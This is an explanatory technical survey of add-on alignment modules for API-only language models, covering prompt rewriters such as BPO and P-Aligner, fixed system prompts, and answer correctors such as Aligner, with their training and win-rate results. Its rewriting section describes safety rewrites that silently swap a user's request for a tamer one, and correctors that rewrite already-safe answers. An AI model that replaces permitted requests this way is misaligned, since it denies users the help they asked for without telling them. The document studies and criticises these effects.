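# Add-on alignment modules for black-box language models

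## What an alignment module is and what an API lets it reach

An add-on alignment module is separate software that changes what a language model's users receive without changing the model's weights. It may rewrite a request before the model reads it, revise the answer afterwards, pick one of several answers, or shift the probabilities of individual words as the model writes. In this literature, alignment means bringing a model's answers closer to what people want and away from what they would object to. The model beneath the module is called the upstream model, as in *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The upstream model and its modules together form the composed system, and users interact only with that system.

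Many of the strongest language models run only on their makers' servers. Customers reach them through an API, an interface that takes text over the network and returns text. The kinds of module a customer can build depend on what else the API exposes, and the newest models' APIs expose less than those of their predecessors.

### How a model writes, and how training shapes it

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the request $x$ and the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one, and the token joins the text for the next round. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these steps:

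$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the model with its weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. Two common settings affect the draw. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and top_p limits the draw to the most likely tokens, up to a given share of the total probability. Because tokens are drawn at random, the same request can produce different answers. Many recent models also generate reasoning by the same process before they answer.

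A pretrained-only model has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because the web contains lists of questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example requests with good answers, adjusting its weights to make those answers more probable. SFT minimizes the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the example requests $x$ and answers $y$.

Examples of good answers are expensive to write, and people find it easier to say which of two answers they like better. Records of such choices are preference data: a request, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. The judgments can come from people or from another AI model. A reward model learns from these pairs to give any answer a score $r(x, y)$, usually on the assumption that

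$$\Pr(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A lead of two points then means that the higher-scoring answer wins about 88% of the time.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm, often one named PPO, moves the weights toward answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for straying far from the starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, skips the separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, each measured against a frozen copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, by minimizing

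$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets how closely the model stays to the copy.

The usual standard for an aligned answer is that it should be helpful, harmless and honest. A helpful answer does what the user needs, a harmless one does not assist or cause injury, and an honest one does not assert falsehoods. These criteria can conflict. For example, a refusal to discuss medication is usually harmless but almost never helpful.

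### Reasons to leave the weights alone

SFT, RLHF and DPO all need write access to the weights, which customers of a closed model don't have. The simplest reason *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives for working on the prompt instead is that outside users could not train GPT-4 or Claude 2 with these methods. This reason doesn't apply to open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify.

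The second reason is the saving in training resources. Ji and colleagues trained a corrector, a module that revises finished answers, with 7 billion parameters (individual weights). They estimate that aligning a 70-billion-parameter model takes 11.25 times as many training resources with DPO as training the corrector does, and 22.5 times as many with RLHF, assuming that RLHF's four component models are all the same size. For a 7-billion-parameter upstream model, the ratios drop to 1.125 and 2.25, so nearly all of the saving comes from training a smaller model. The figures leave out the extra computation at run time, when every answer passes through a second model. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* that fine-tuning also takes far fewer resources with adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while the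 rest stay frozen. "Training-free" is a loose label, since many modules need training even though the upstream model does not.

A module can also be quicker to update than the model itself. Rules for what a model may say change with laws, markets and scandals, and retraining is a slow way to respond. Pan and colleagues point out that developers can switch the aims of a prompt-based method on the fly. They add that fine-tuning can overwrite things the model knew before. A module avoids this risk because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. If a module is model-agnostic, meaning that one round of training or design serves many upstream models, a business that changes its upstream model every few months can keep the same module.

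### The composed system as a formula

Let $P$ be a component that changes the request and $C$ one that turns the upstream model's output into the delivered answer $z$. The composed system then works in three steps:

$$x \;\rightarrow\; P(x), \qquad y_1, \dots, y_n \sim \pi(\cdot \mid P(x)), \qquad z = C(x;\, y_1, \dots, y_n)$$

The middle step says that the upstream model, given the changed request, produces $n$ answers. Often $n$ is 1. If $C$ is itself a language model, its output varies from try to try as well, and the probability of delivering $z$ is a sum over everything the upstream model might have written:

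$$\pi'(z \mid x) = \sum_{y} C(z \mid x, y)\, \pi(y \mid P(x))$$

Ji and colleagues give this formula for the case where $P$ leaves the request unchanged. In both versions, $C$ receives the user's original request $x$ alongside the answer. A corrector that received only $P(x)$ could not detect that the rewriter had changed the question.

Each kind of module occupies a place in the formula:

- A prompt rewriter is $P$, with a $C$ that passes the answer through untouched. A fixed system prompt, a block of standing instructions ahead of the user's message, is the simplest $P$ of all.
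- A corrector is a $C$ that takes one answer and writes another.
- A selector is a $C$ that takes several answers and returns one of them, as a rule the one with the highest score from a reward model. It writes nothing itself.
- A gate is a classifier or router that decides, from $x$ or from $y$, whether $P$ or $C$ acts at all, and which version of it.
- Token-probability methods sit in neither place. They replace $\pi$ with an altered distribution at every token, so they need more than text.

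Pan and colleagues similarly divide the field into methods that act before, during and after decoding, the process of sampling tokens.

In a made-up example, an upstream model answers a harmless medical question properly 70% of the time and refuses the other 30%. A corrector that turns 80% of refusals into proper answers, and leaves everything else unchanged, raises the rate of proper answers to 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 94%. A rewriter that cuts refusals to 10% raises it to 90%. Using both gives 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 98%. The joint gain is 28 points, less than the 44-point sum of the separate gains (24 and 20), because the rewriter has already removed most of the refusals that the corrector would have repaired.

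### Seven levels of access

Strictly, black-box access means only sending text to a model and receiving text back. Providers have at various times offered other forms of access, and each makes more kinds of module possible.

| Access | What the developer can do | Modules it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Send a request and read the answer | Prompt rewriters, correctors, gates that read text |
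| Repeated sampling | Obtain several answers to one request | Selectors |
| System prompt | Set standing instructions ahead of the user's message | Fixed rules and worked examples; rewriters that adapt the rules to the request |
| Answer prefilling | Write the first words of the answer and let the model continue | Modules that steer the opening, or that take turns with the model partway through |
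| Log-probabilities | Read the logarithms of the probabilities of likely next tokens | Gates that react to the model's uncertainty; some token-probability methods |
| Visible reasoning | Read what the model writes before its answer | Gates and correctors that check the reasoning as well as the answer |
| Weights | Run the model, read its internal activations and alter them | Every kind, including full control of token probabilities |

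Prefilling and log-probabilities are much more useful together than either is alone. A developer who has both can request one token, read the likely candidates, choose among them using a second model, add the choice to the prefilled text and repeat. This is slow and takes one request per token, but it approximates control over decoding fairly well without access to the model's weights.

The flagship models of late 2026 no longer offer this combination. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 3 September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was released, lists no support on that model for custom temperature or top_p values or for log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove these settings whenever reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before answering, is anything other than "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna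 do, so a developer who wants token probabilities from this family has to use one of these lesser models with reasoning turned off.

Anthropic once promoted prefilling as a distinctive strength of its models. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling for skipping preambles, forcing a data format and keeping a character consistent in role-play. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request to either model with a prefilled answer now returns an error. Under the same guide, developers should leave out the sampling settings temperature, top_p and top_k, and reasoning is always on. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 7 October 2026 list prefilling and the sampling settings among the things that can make a request to the small Claude Haiku 5.5 fail.

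The available information on Google's API is less complete. The API vendor EvoLink, reporting on Google's migration guide for Gemini 3.6 Flash, says the API now rejects a request whose last turn belongs to the model, which rules out prefilling, and accepts the sampling settings but ignores them. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach also reports the second change. That change is harder to notice, because a selector that relies on a high temperature for variety will keep running without an error message but lose control over that variety. The availability of log-probabilities is less clear. An older reference to Google's Vertex API by the developer mixaill76 lists them for up to 20 candidate tokens, and also lists up to eight answers per request. EvoLink reports that the Gemini 3 series no longer supports the setting for several answers. By November 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise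 Agent Platform release notes* include Gemini 4 Neon, and that generation may have different limits.

A developer can still send the same request eight times and pay for eight answers, but the setting that made those answers differ more from one another is no longer available.

Customers mostly receive a summary of a model's reasoning. Google returns summarized versions of the raw thoughts, according to its *Gemini thinking*. OpenAI includes a summary option in its reasoning settings. Claude Haiku 5.5 omits the text of its reasoning unless the developer asks for a summary, according to Anthropic's documentation. A gate that inspects these summaries cannot catch anything they leave out.

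Claude's API limits how a module can change a conversation's history. The API returns the model's reasoning as encrypted blocks, which the application sends back at each turn so that the model can continue from it. With Claude Fable 5.2, a request fails with an error if anything before a block, including the system prompt and earlier messages, differs from what the model originally read. A module that writes a new system prompt for each turn will therefore cause an error as soon as it sends an old block back. A prompt rewriter avoids the error if the application stores the rewritten request and keeps sending that version instead of the user's original words. Developers can have the API discard the affected blocks, but the model then works without that reasoning, and Anthropic recommends the setting only as a stopgap.

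The upstream model that an API customer reaches may itself be a composed system. Anthropic runs safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2 that can decline a request, and it lets developers send declined requests to an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment during agent work, and its checks can halt a conversation for review. In the formula, $\pi$ therefore stands for the whole system behind the API, including the provider's checks. A provider could change those checks without changing the model's weights, and this would change the behavior that a customer's module was built around.

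Only text and the system prompt remain accessible on all the flagship models. That is enough for rewriters, correctors, selectors and gates that read text. With few exceptions, methods that use token probabilities now need open weights.

### From activations to text

Early work needed access to the model's internals while it ran. Plug and Play Language Models, a 2019 method from a team led by researchers at Uber, paired GPT-2 with small classifiers for attributes such as topic or sentiment. At each token, the method used the classifier's gradient, the direction of change that would raise its score, to shift the model's internal activations toward the desired attribute without changing its weights.

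As the best models moved behind APIs, researchers turned to what they could still change. Cheng and colleagues trace automatic prompt design back to AutoPrompt (2020), which searched for prompts that improved a model's performance on a given task. LLM-Augmenter, a Microsoft system from early 2023, added several components around ChatGPT. One fetched evidence from outside sources, and another built a prompt around it. A third scored the draft answer, for instance on factual accuracy, and wrote feedback for the next prompt. The system repeated these steps until a draft passed. It mainly targeted hallucinations, which are confidently stated falsehoods, and reduced them considerably in ChatGPT.

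Later in 2023, URIAL made light interventions look more promising. Pan and colleagues report that it used one system prompt and three worked examples to bring pretrained-only models to a level comparable with fine-tuned ones. This suggests that a good part of alignment might consist of drawing out abilities a model already has, which a module could do from outside.

Black-Box Prompt Optimization (BPO), from late 2023, and Aligner, from early 2024, then gave the field its present form. BPO trained a model to rewrite users' requests, and Aligner trained one to correct the answers. Unlike LLM-Augmenter, both used preference data for training, and each offered a single trained module for use with many upstream models, including closed ones.

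### What a net win rate measures

BPO's headline result was a "22% increase in the win rate" for ChatGPT. Similar figures appear throughout the literature on modules and are easy to misread.

They come from paired comparisons. The upstream model answers a set of test requests once with the module and once without. A judge model, a language model in the role of referee, reads each pair and names the better answer or declares a tie. The net win rate is

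$$\text{net win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}$$

With 60 wins, 9 ties and 31 losses in 100 comparisons, it comes to +29 points. Papers often call this a 29% improvement.

The example is close to a real test by Cheng and colleagues, who compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with and without their rewriter on the 80 questions of Vicuna Eval, with GPT-4 as judge. The rewritten prompts won 60.0% of the comparisons, tied 8.7% and lost 31.3%, a net gain of 28.7 percentage points. The net gains on three other test sets were 13.1, 26.0 and 20.0 points. The 22 in the headline is the average of the four.

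The 22% figure is based only on how often the judge preferred each side, and a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one, so it doesn't mean the answers became 22% better. A net win rate is also always double the rise in an ordinary win rate above 50%, the rate that two equally good systems would reach. If each tie counts as half a win, the module in the 60–9–31 example wins 64.5% of the time, 14.5 points above that baseline, and its net win rate is 29%.

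Very different modules can have the same net score. A module that wins 29 comparisons, ties 71 and loses none also scores +29, but the judge rated none of its answers worse, compared with almost a third in the 60–9–31 case. For a developer deciding whether to put a module in front of every request, the number of losses can matter more than the net score.

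## Rewriting the prompt before the model reads it

A language model's answer depends heavily on the wording of the request, and many users write requests that are short, vague or missing necessary details. A prompt rewriter tries to fill these gaps. The best-known one built for alignment is still Black-Box Prompt Optimization (BPO), from Cheng and colleagues.

### How BPO learned to rewrite

BPO's training data came from four public preference datasets. OASST1, HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena Conversations contain human judgments of answers, while Alpaca-GPT4 contains GPT-4's judgments. Cheng and colleagues kept only the Alpaca-GPT4 examples in which GPT-4's answer beat one by the older text-davinci-003. They drew 15,000 requests from the four datasets, each with a preferred and a rejected answer.

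ChatGPT then used these judgments to improve the requests. For each request, it had to compare the two answers for correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness, then rewrite the request so that a model would be more likely to produce something like the preferred answer. It had to keep all the information in the original request, without answering it or importing detailed constraints from the preferred answer. For the three human-judged datasets, it also had to turn any unsafe request into a harmless one on the same topic. After filtering, Cheng and colleagues had 14,395 pairs of original and rewritten requests.

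On these pairs they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, an open-weight model from Meta, with the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning, averaged over tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(x_t \mid X_{\text{user}}, x_{<t})$$

Here $X_{\text{user}}$ is the original request, $x_t$ is the $t$-th token of ChatGPT's rewrite, and $N$ is the number of tokens in that rewrite. This training uses neither a reward model nor an upstream model, so one rewriter can serve many upstream models.

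The two answers don't appear in the loss either. At run time the rewriter receives only the request, so it has to predict from the wording alone what ChatGPT inferred with access to both answers. At best it learns general patterns, such as which additions tended to go with preferred answers across thousands of requests.

*MAGA-Bench* (2026) reproduces a fixed template that wraps the user's request in an instruction to improve the prompt so as to get "a more helpful and harmless response". Given "Tell me about Harry Potter" in this template, the rewriter returns a request for a detailed overview of the franchise, covering its origins, main characters, magical world and themes. The upstream model reads this request instead of the original, and will probably organize its answer around the four topics. The rewriter samples at a temperature of 0.6, so it could rewrite the same request differently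 next time.

### What BPO gained in 2023

Cheng and colleagues tested BPO on five models behind APIs, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the net win rate of each model with BPO against the same model without it.

| Upstream model | Vicuna Eval (80 requests) | Self-Instruct Eval (252) | Dolly Eval (200) | BPO-test (200) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +28.7 | +13.1 | +26.0 | +20.0 | +22.0 |
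| GPT-4 | +6.3 | +2.0 | +28.0 | +4.0 | +10.1 |
| Claude 2 | +20.0 | +10.3 | +2.0 | +3.0 | +8.8 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | +37.6 | +9.1 | +4.5 | +0.5 | +12.9 |
| text-bison (Google) | +40.0 | +15.9 | +14.5 | +11.5 | +20.5 |

Most of GPT-4's average gain comes from Dolly Eval. Without that set, the average drops from 10.1 points to 4.1. Each of the three remaining gains is smaller than its standard error, which is about 10 points for Vicuna Eval and 6 for the other two, so none is clearly different from zero. A second judge, Claude 1.3, showed the same pattern, with a gain of 24.0 points on Dolly Eval and gains of 2.4 to 7.6 on the other sets. For the two Claude models, most of the gain came from Vicuna Eval, the smallest set. BPO-test draws on the same four datasets as the training data, yet three of the five models gained 4 points or less on it. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and text-bison gained more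 than 10 points on every set.

Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the preference data mattered. When they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve each request without any preference feedback, the net win rate fell from 22.0 to 4.6. The gap varied widely across the test sets. On Vicuna Eval's open-ended questions, direct rewriting did almost as well as BPO (+26.3 against +28.7 for BPO), but on Self-Instruct Eval it made the answers worse (−18.7 against +13.1 for BPO). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference data, because the rewriting model also changed from a fine-tuned Llama model to a prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo. A cleaner test would have trained the same Llama model on rewrites that ChatGPT produced without seeing the preference data.

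The comparison with training used Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model. Vicuna with BPO beat Vicuna trained with PPO by 13.8 points and roughly tied with Vicuna trained with DPO (+0.2). PPO may have been a weak baseline, since it improved the original model by only 7.0 points, compared with 20.4 for DPO. Adding BPO to the DPO-trained model gained another 12.8 points, and the corresponding gain on the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna was 11.2. Rewriting and training therefore seem to fix partly different problems, so a developer with access to the weights may still benefit from a rewriter.

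### What the rewriter adds and what it damages

A rewriter's output is readable, so its habits are easy to study. Cheng and colleagues went through 500 rewrites and found four common kinds of edit, which can overlap:

- Some rewrites ask for an explanation. A request to evaluate (6+2)*(2-2) becomes a request for the answer with every step of the calculation.
- Others elaborate a terse or careless request. "you like anime?" becomes a full sentence, and a request for an app name comes to specify that the name should be unique and catchy.
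- Another common edit adds hints about what to cover. A question about the differences between Linux and OpenBSD gains a list of aspects to compare, including package management, licensing and security.
- Safety edits add a reminder to keep the answer harmless or replace the request with a safer one. A request for a drinking game comes out with a demand for safety guidelines.

*MAGA-Bench* describes BPO's typical output as the user's core request followed by a descriptive suffix. This is usually harmless when the request is only a question, but riskier when it includes material to work on, such as a passage to summarize. BPO tended to alter the passage as well as the instruction, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to a lack of long examples in the training data. In another case, the user supplied a text and asked for five facts about dolphins from it. BPO kept the request for five facts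 about dolphins but dropped the text.

The other weakness was in mathematics, where Cheng and colleagues report that the rewriter seemed not to have learned how to improve requests. They also report an average gain of over 10 points on the closed tasks in their test sets, including mathematics, reasoning and coding, but much of that gain probably came from tasks other than mathematics.

Some errors came from the preference data. In one case, the rewriter changed a request for a short essay on the Second World War into a request for a detailed one. Cheng and colleagues traced this to training examples in which annotators had preferred an answer that broke the user's constraint. A rewriter trained on such examples can learn to replace what the user asked for with what annotators liked.

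### When a rewrite changes what the user meant

Adding anything to a prompt requires guessing what the user wants. If the guess is wrong, the upstream model may give an excellent answer to a question the user didn't ask, and the user can't see why. Repeated rewriting makes the problem easier to see. Cheng and colleagues ran requests through BPO up to five times, and the net win rate rose for four rounds, then dipped slightly. One request was about what would have happened if Alan Turing had not cracked the Enigma code. After two rounds, it specifically mentioned the length of the war and the Holocaust. After five, it also included a chain of events in which the code stayed unbroken and "the Holocaust could have been prevented", which makes little sense as a consequence of failing to break the code.

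Safety edits deliberately change a prompt's meaning. BPO turned a question about how to hot-wire a car into one about security measures that prevent theft. Someone who has lost the keys to an old car would get advice on a different subject instead of help or a refusal. A user who got a refusal would at least know that the system had declined the request.

In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) looked at how often rewriting changes the intent of real requests. They took ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection in which users had shown dissatisfaction, and had language models rewrite the request that led to the disappointing answer. Five of the researchers checked 100 rewrites, with at least two people rating each. They judged that 74 kept the user's intent well, 21 kept it somewhat and 5 did worse. Rewrites that only tidied the structure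 or cut words mostly kept the intent. In software requests, the intent tended to change when the rewriter made the goal more specific. Most of the poor results came from writing requests, typically ones for explicit or inappropriate content, which the rewriter replaced with something tamer.

The raters also identified assumptions made by the rewriter in 74 of the 100 cases. One losing rewrite, for example, assumed that the user had the 2016 version of Excel. The raters found the assumptions very plausible in 65% of these cases, but plausibility did not clearly predict whether the answer improved. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that early in a conversation, a model should ask a follow-up question instead of guessing. BPO can't do this because it handles single requests and always passes a prompt on to the upstream model.

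When GPT-4o served as rewriter, chatbot and judge, its answers to the rewritten requests beat the answers in the old log in about 80% of comparisons. This figure overstates the effect of rewriting, because the new answers were not compared with GPT-4o's answers to the original requests. When Llama-3-8B both rewrote and answered the requests, the new answers won only 36% of comparisons, but they won 59% when GPT-4o answered Llama's rewrites, so the choice of chatbot matters a great deal. The judge also saw each answer with the version of the request it responded to, so it could reward a new answer for fitting the rewrite even where the rewrite departed from the user's question.

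### Later rewriters

*PAS* (Zheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) leaves the user's request unchanged and appends a short supplement, ideally under 30 words. A model trained on about 9,000 examples, with no preference data, writes the supplement. It can still push the answer in an unwanted direction, but it can't delete a passage or change a number in the request.

Zheng and colleagues also retested BPO on six upstream models, using Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which they scored with and without a correction for answer length. BPO raised the average of the three scores by only 1.9 points. It slightly lowered that average for Qwen2-72B and for a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model it had done best on in 2023. On Arena-Hard, BPO lowered the six-model average from 49.6 to 49.2. PAS did better, adding 8.0 points overall, but its gain on AlpacaEval shrank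 from 14.4 points to 5.2 after the length correction, so much of the raw gain probably came from longer answers. PAS also benefited from a newer base model, Qwen2-7B. When it used BPO's base model instead, its lead over BPO narrowed from 6.1 points to 3.4.

Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *P-Aligner*, kept BPO's design but replaced ChatGPT's single attempt at each rewrite with a search. Their starting point was a list of ten principles, such as improving the tone, adding background or asking for verification of a solution. GPT-4 applied one principle at a time to a request, which produced a tree of successive rewrites. For each rewrite $x'$, Llama-3.1-8B wrote three answers, and the average score from a reward model $R$ became the score of the rewrite:

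$$r(x') = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{j=1}^{3} R(x_0, y_j), \qquad y_j \sim M(\cdot \mid x')$$

$M$ is the model that wrote the answers, and $x_0$ is the user's original request. Scoring against $x_0$ is a sensible guard against drift, because a good answer to a different question should score low. The search, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, divided its effort between the most promising rewrites and the least explored ones. Song and colleagues ran it on 10,000 requests, took the best and worst rewrite from each tree as a preference pair, and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the pairs with DPO. The finished module rewrites a request in one pass, which takes about 0.1 seconds, compared with 5.3 seconds for the full search with GPT-4.

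On BPO's four test sets, GPT-4 Turbo's average win rate against reference answers from GPT-4o was 58% with P-Aligner, 22% with BPO and 7% with unchanged requests. For Gemma-2-SimPO, an open-weight model that already had preference training, the figures were 77%, 67% and 62%. P-Aligner's gains over BPO, 35 and 10 points, are larger than the headline gains of 28.35 and 8.69 points that Song and colleagues report. The headline figures fit if they include Arena-Hard as a fifth set, where P-Aligner gained only about 1 and 4 points over BPO. Song and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's requests are already specific and clear, which leaves less to improve.

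The large gains on the older sets also call for caution, because P-Aligner's rewrites often politely ask for more detail, which lengthens the answers, and Song and colleagues give no length-corrected scores. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B answered a question about fighting recessions in two sentences, but gave a ten-point list in response to P-Aligner's version. In another, a user asked who sang lead for Aerosmith. BPO left the question unchanged, and Gemma answered in a sentence. P-Aligner turned it into a request for information about the vocalist of a "renowned American rock band", and Gemma added a paragraph on Steven Tyler's voice and stage presence. A judge may well prefer the longer answer, even though the user asked only for a name.

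*POaaS* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts explicit limits on rewriting. Its rewriter is designed for small models that run on phones and similar devices. Lightweight checks first score the request for typos, completeness, fluency and clarity, and a request that scores well enough passes through unchanged. Otherwise, up to three specialized models correct the typos, rephrase the request or add a few facts. The system rejects an edit that strays too far from the original wording, adds too much text, or drops names, numbers or quotations. Because deleting the word "not" can reverse a request's meaning while barely changing its wording, a separate guard model also checks the edits. Average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks rose from 63.7% to 66.0% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 70.1% to 71.5% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

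When answers can be checked, a rewriter can learn from whether they are correct instead of from preferences. *Rewrite What Matters* (2026) describes a rewriter for multilingual reasoning problems. It writes several versions of each problem, a frozen model tries to solve them, and reinforcement learning favors the versions that lead to the correct answer. The rewriter is instructed to keep all facts, numbers and constraints. This is a natural approach to the mathematical requests where BPO had trouble, but it doesn't transfer directly to advice or essays, which have no answer key.

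### One prompt for every request

The main alternative to a learned rewriter is a fixed system prompt. It needs no second model at run time, and a developer can read it, test it and know exactly what the upstream model will receive. Pan and colleagues describe a very simple version, "self-reminders", which wrap each user's message in instructions for ChatGPT to respond responsibly. The weakness of a fixed prompt is that the same instructions have to suit every request.

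In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) use 20 preference pairs to write a fixed system prompt. Their system proposes rules that would explain the choices in those pairs, tests the rules on other pairs, and combines the ones that pass into the prompt. In specialized areas such as code, mathematics and therapy responses, a model with this prompt usually beat the same model trained with DPO on about 1,000 pairs. On HH-RLHF's general requests for help, the prompt scored 0.55, barely above chance, while DPO scored 0.70. Krishnan and colleagues explain that preferences across such varied tasks don't reduce to one short set of rules. The results also depend heavily on the judge model. With the same settings, the prompt won 58% of comparisons with DPO on the general requests according to one judge and 29% according to another.

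A developer can also search automatically for the best prompt for a task. OPRO shows a language model the earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. EvoPrompt has a language model mutate and combine a population of prompts, and keeps the best. ProTeGi has a language model criticize a prompt's failures, then uses the criticism to edit the prompt, much as training uses a gradient. These methods need a set of examples and a way to score the results, so they suit tasks like classifying support tickets better than open conversation. *PrefPO* (2026) replaces the scores with preferences and uses the feedback from a comparison to guide the next revision. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the search should also account for how the system samples and combines its answers.

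Cheng and colleagues compared BPO with OPRO on eight categories of request, using OPRO to search for a separate prompt in each. BPO improved results in most categories, while OPRO worsened them in more than half. For summarization, one OPRO search ended with the prompt "Can you summarize the advantages and disadvantages of this technique?", which suits few passages other than descriptions of techniques. Shim and colleagues found that both OPRO and EvoPrompt lowered accuracy on their small models, by about 4 to 7 points on average. Both groups had developed rival methods, and Shim and colleagues had the small model run the search itself, whereas OPRO's designers used large models for that step. The results are evidence against using these searches for varied requests or on weak hardware, but they provide little evidence about narrow tasks where a strong model does the searching.

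A prompt that improves the average score can still make individual answers worse. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) counts the questions that each prompt revision fixes and breaks across five benchmarks, and finds that the overall score hides many of these changes. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns of the same problem in products, where small fixes to a prompt can gradually degrade other behavior, and recommends running the full set of tests before every change. A learned rewriter can also break individual requests, and it is harder to test because it edits each request differently. It also has to run on every request. *RLPE* (2026) avoids this by training a model to write one shared prompt for each task, after which the trained model is no longer needed.

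Song and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison of the two approaches. They tested Llama-3.1-8B with and without URIAL, the fixed prompt with three worked examples, and combined each version with BPO and P-Aligner. The table shows average win rates against GPT-4o's answers across the four test sets.

| | Original request | BPO | P-Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed prompt | 1.2% | 4.9% | 23.2% |
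| URIAL | 14.4% | 15.2% | 24.4% |

The fixed prompt alone did far better than BPO, and adding BPO to it gained less than a point. P-Aligner beat the fixed prompt, but it added only 10 points to the model with URIAL, compared with 22 to the bare model. Song and colleagues left out system prompts in all their experiments, but commercial products normally have one. A developer who already has a good system prompt should therefore expect a smaller gain from a rewriter than the published gains.

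## Correcting the answer after the model has written it

A corrector works from the model's finished answer, so unlike a prompt rewriter, it doesn't have to predict what the model will get wrong. It can fix mistakes that couldn't be foreseen from the request, and it can leave good answers unchanged. But it needs enough knowledge to tell good answers from bad ones, and most published correctors are much smaller than the models they correct. The best-known corrector is Aligner.

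### How Aligner learned to correct

Ji and colleagues collected 27,000 queries from HH-RLHF, from the training set of Stanford's Alpaca model, from conversations that chatbot users had shared online, and from other sources. Eight open-weight models answered them: three sizes of Vicuna, two of Llama-2-Chat, Alpaca-7B, and two remakes of Alpaca on Llama 2. Filtering left 57,000 query-answer pairs.

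GPT-4 then wrote corrections for about 43% of the pairs, human annotators for 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat for 7%. Ji and colleagues kept answers that were already helpful, harmless and honest, which may account for the remaining 23%. The human annotators first wrote a harmless answer, then used it to write a correction that was also helpful. The two models were told only to remove harmful content, with as few changes as possible and without adding outside information.

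The resulting dataset contained 50,000 triples, each with a query $x$, an original answer $y_o$ and a corrected answer $y_c$. Ji and colleagues used it to fine-tune Gemma-2B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Each model receives the query and the original answer, with an instruction to edit the pair "to make it more helpful and harmless", and learns to produce the corrected answer. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a different input, and it requires changing one line of standard fine-tuning code.

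### Practice in copying

The corrector is trained to copy before it is trained on corrections. In this warm-up, the target for part of the data is the original answer. Without the warm-up, a language model that receives a question and an answer may write its own answer, and a 7-billion-parameter model's answer will usually be worse than GPT-4's. Once the model copies by default, it only has to learn where to depart from the original. Ji and colleagues compare this to residual networks, image-recognition models in which each block of layers learns a change to its input instead of a new output.

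They tried warm-ups on between 2% and 50% of the training data and found that the step improved the final corrector. The warm-up may not matter much, though. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaAligner*, trained a similar corrector with and without one, and leaving it out lowered the average win rate by only 0.8 points on one dataset and 0.5 on another. They also trained the corrector on pairs of equally good answers, which may have had some of the same effect as a warm-up.

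A corrector may also rewrite answers that were already safe. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues at IBM, 2025) tested two released correctors on a mixture of safe and harmful answers, and counted an answer as flagged if the corrector's output no longer closely resembled it. One corrector, ethical-aligner, flagged up to 98.7% of the harmful answers, but only 17.5% to 60% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The rest were safe answers that it had substantially rewritten. Some of those rewrites may have improved the answers in other respects, but the test would still count them as errors. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that a corrector trained to copy safe answers will do so.

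### What the training loss guarantees

Let $C_\phi$ be the corrector with weights $\phi$. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log C_\phi(y_c \mid x, y_o)\big],$$

averaged over the triples. This loss involves only the corrector, but users interact with the composed system, so Ji and colleagues show how the two are related. Applied to $y_c$, with the user's request left unchanged, the earlier formula for the composed system gives

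$$\pi'(y_c \mid x) = \sum_y C_\phi(y_c \mid x, y)\, \pi(y \mid x) \;\geq\; C_\phi(y_c \mid x, y_o)\, \pi(y_o \mid x)$$

The inequality holds because no term in the sum is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as the single term for $y_o$. Taking negative logarithms reverses the inequality and splits the product:

$$-\log \pi'(y_c \mid x) \;\leq\; -\log C_\phi(y_c \mid x, y_o) \;-\; \log \pi(y_o \mid x)$$

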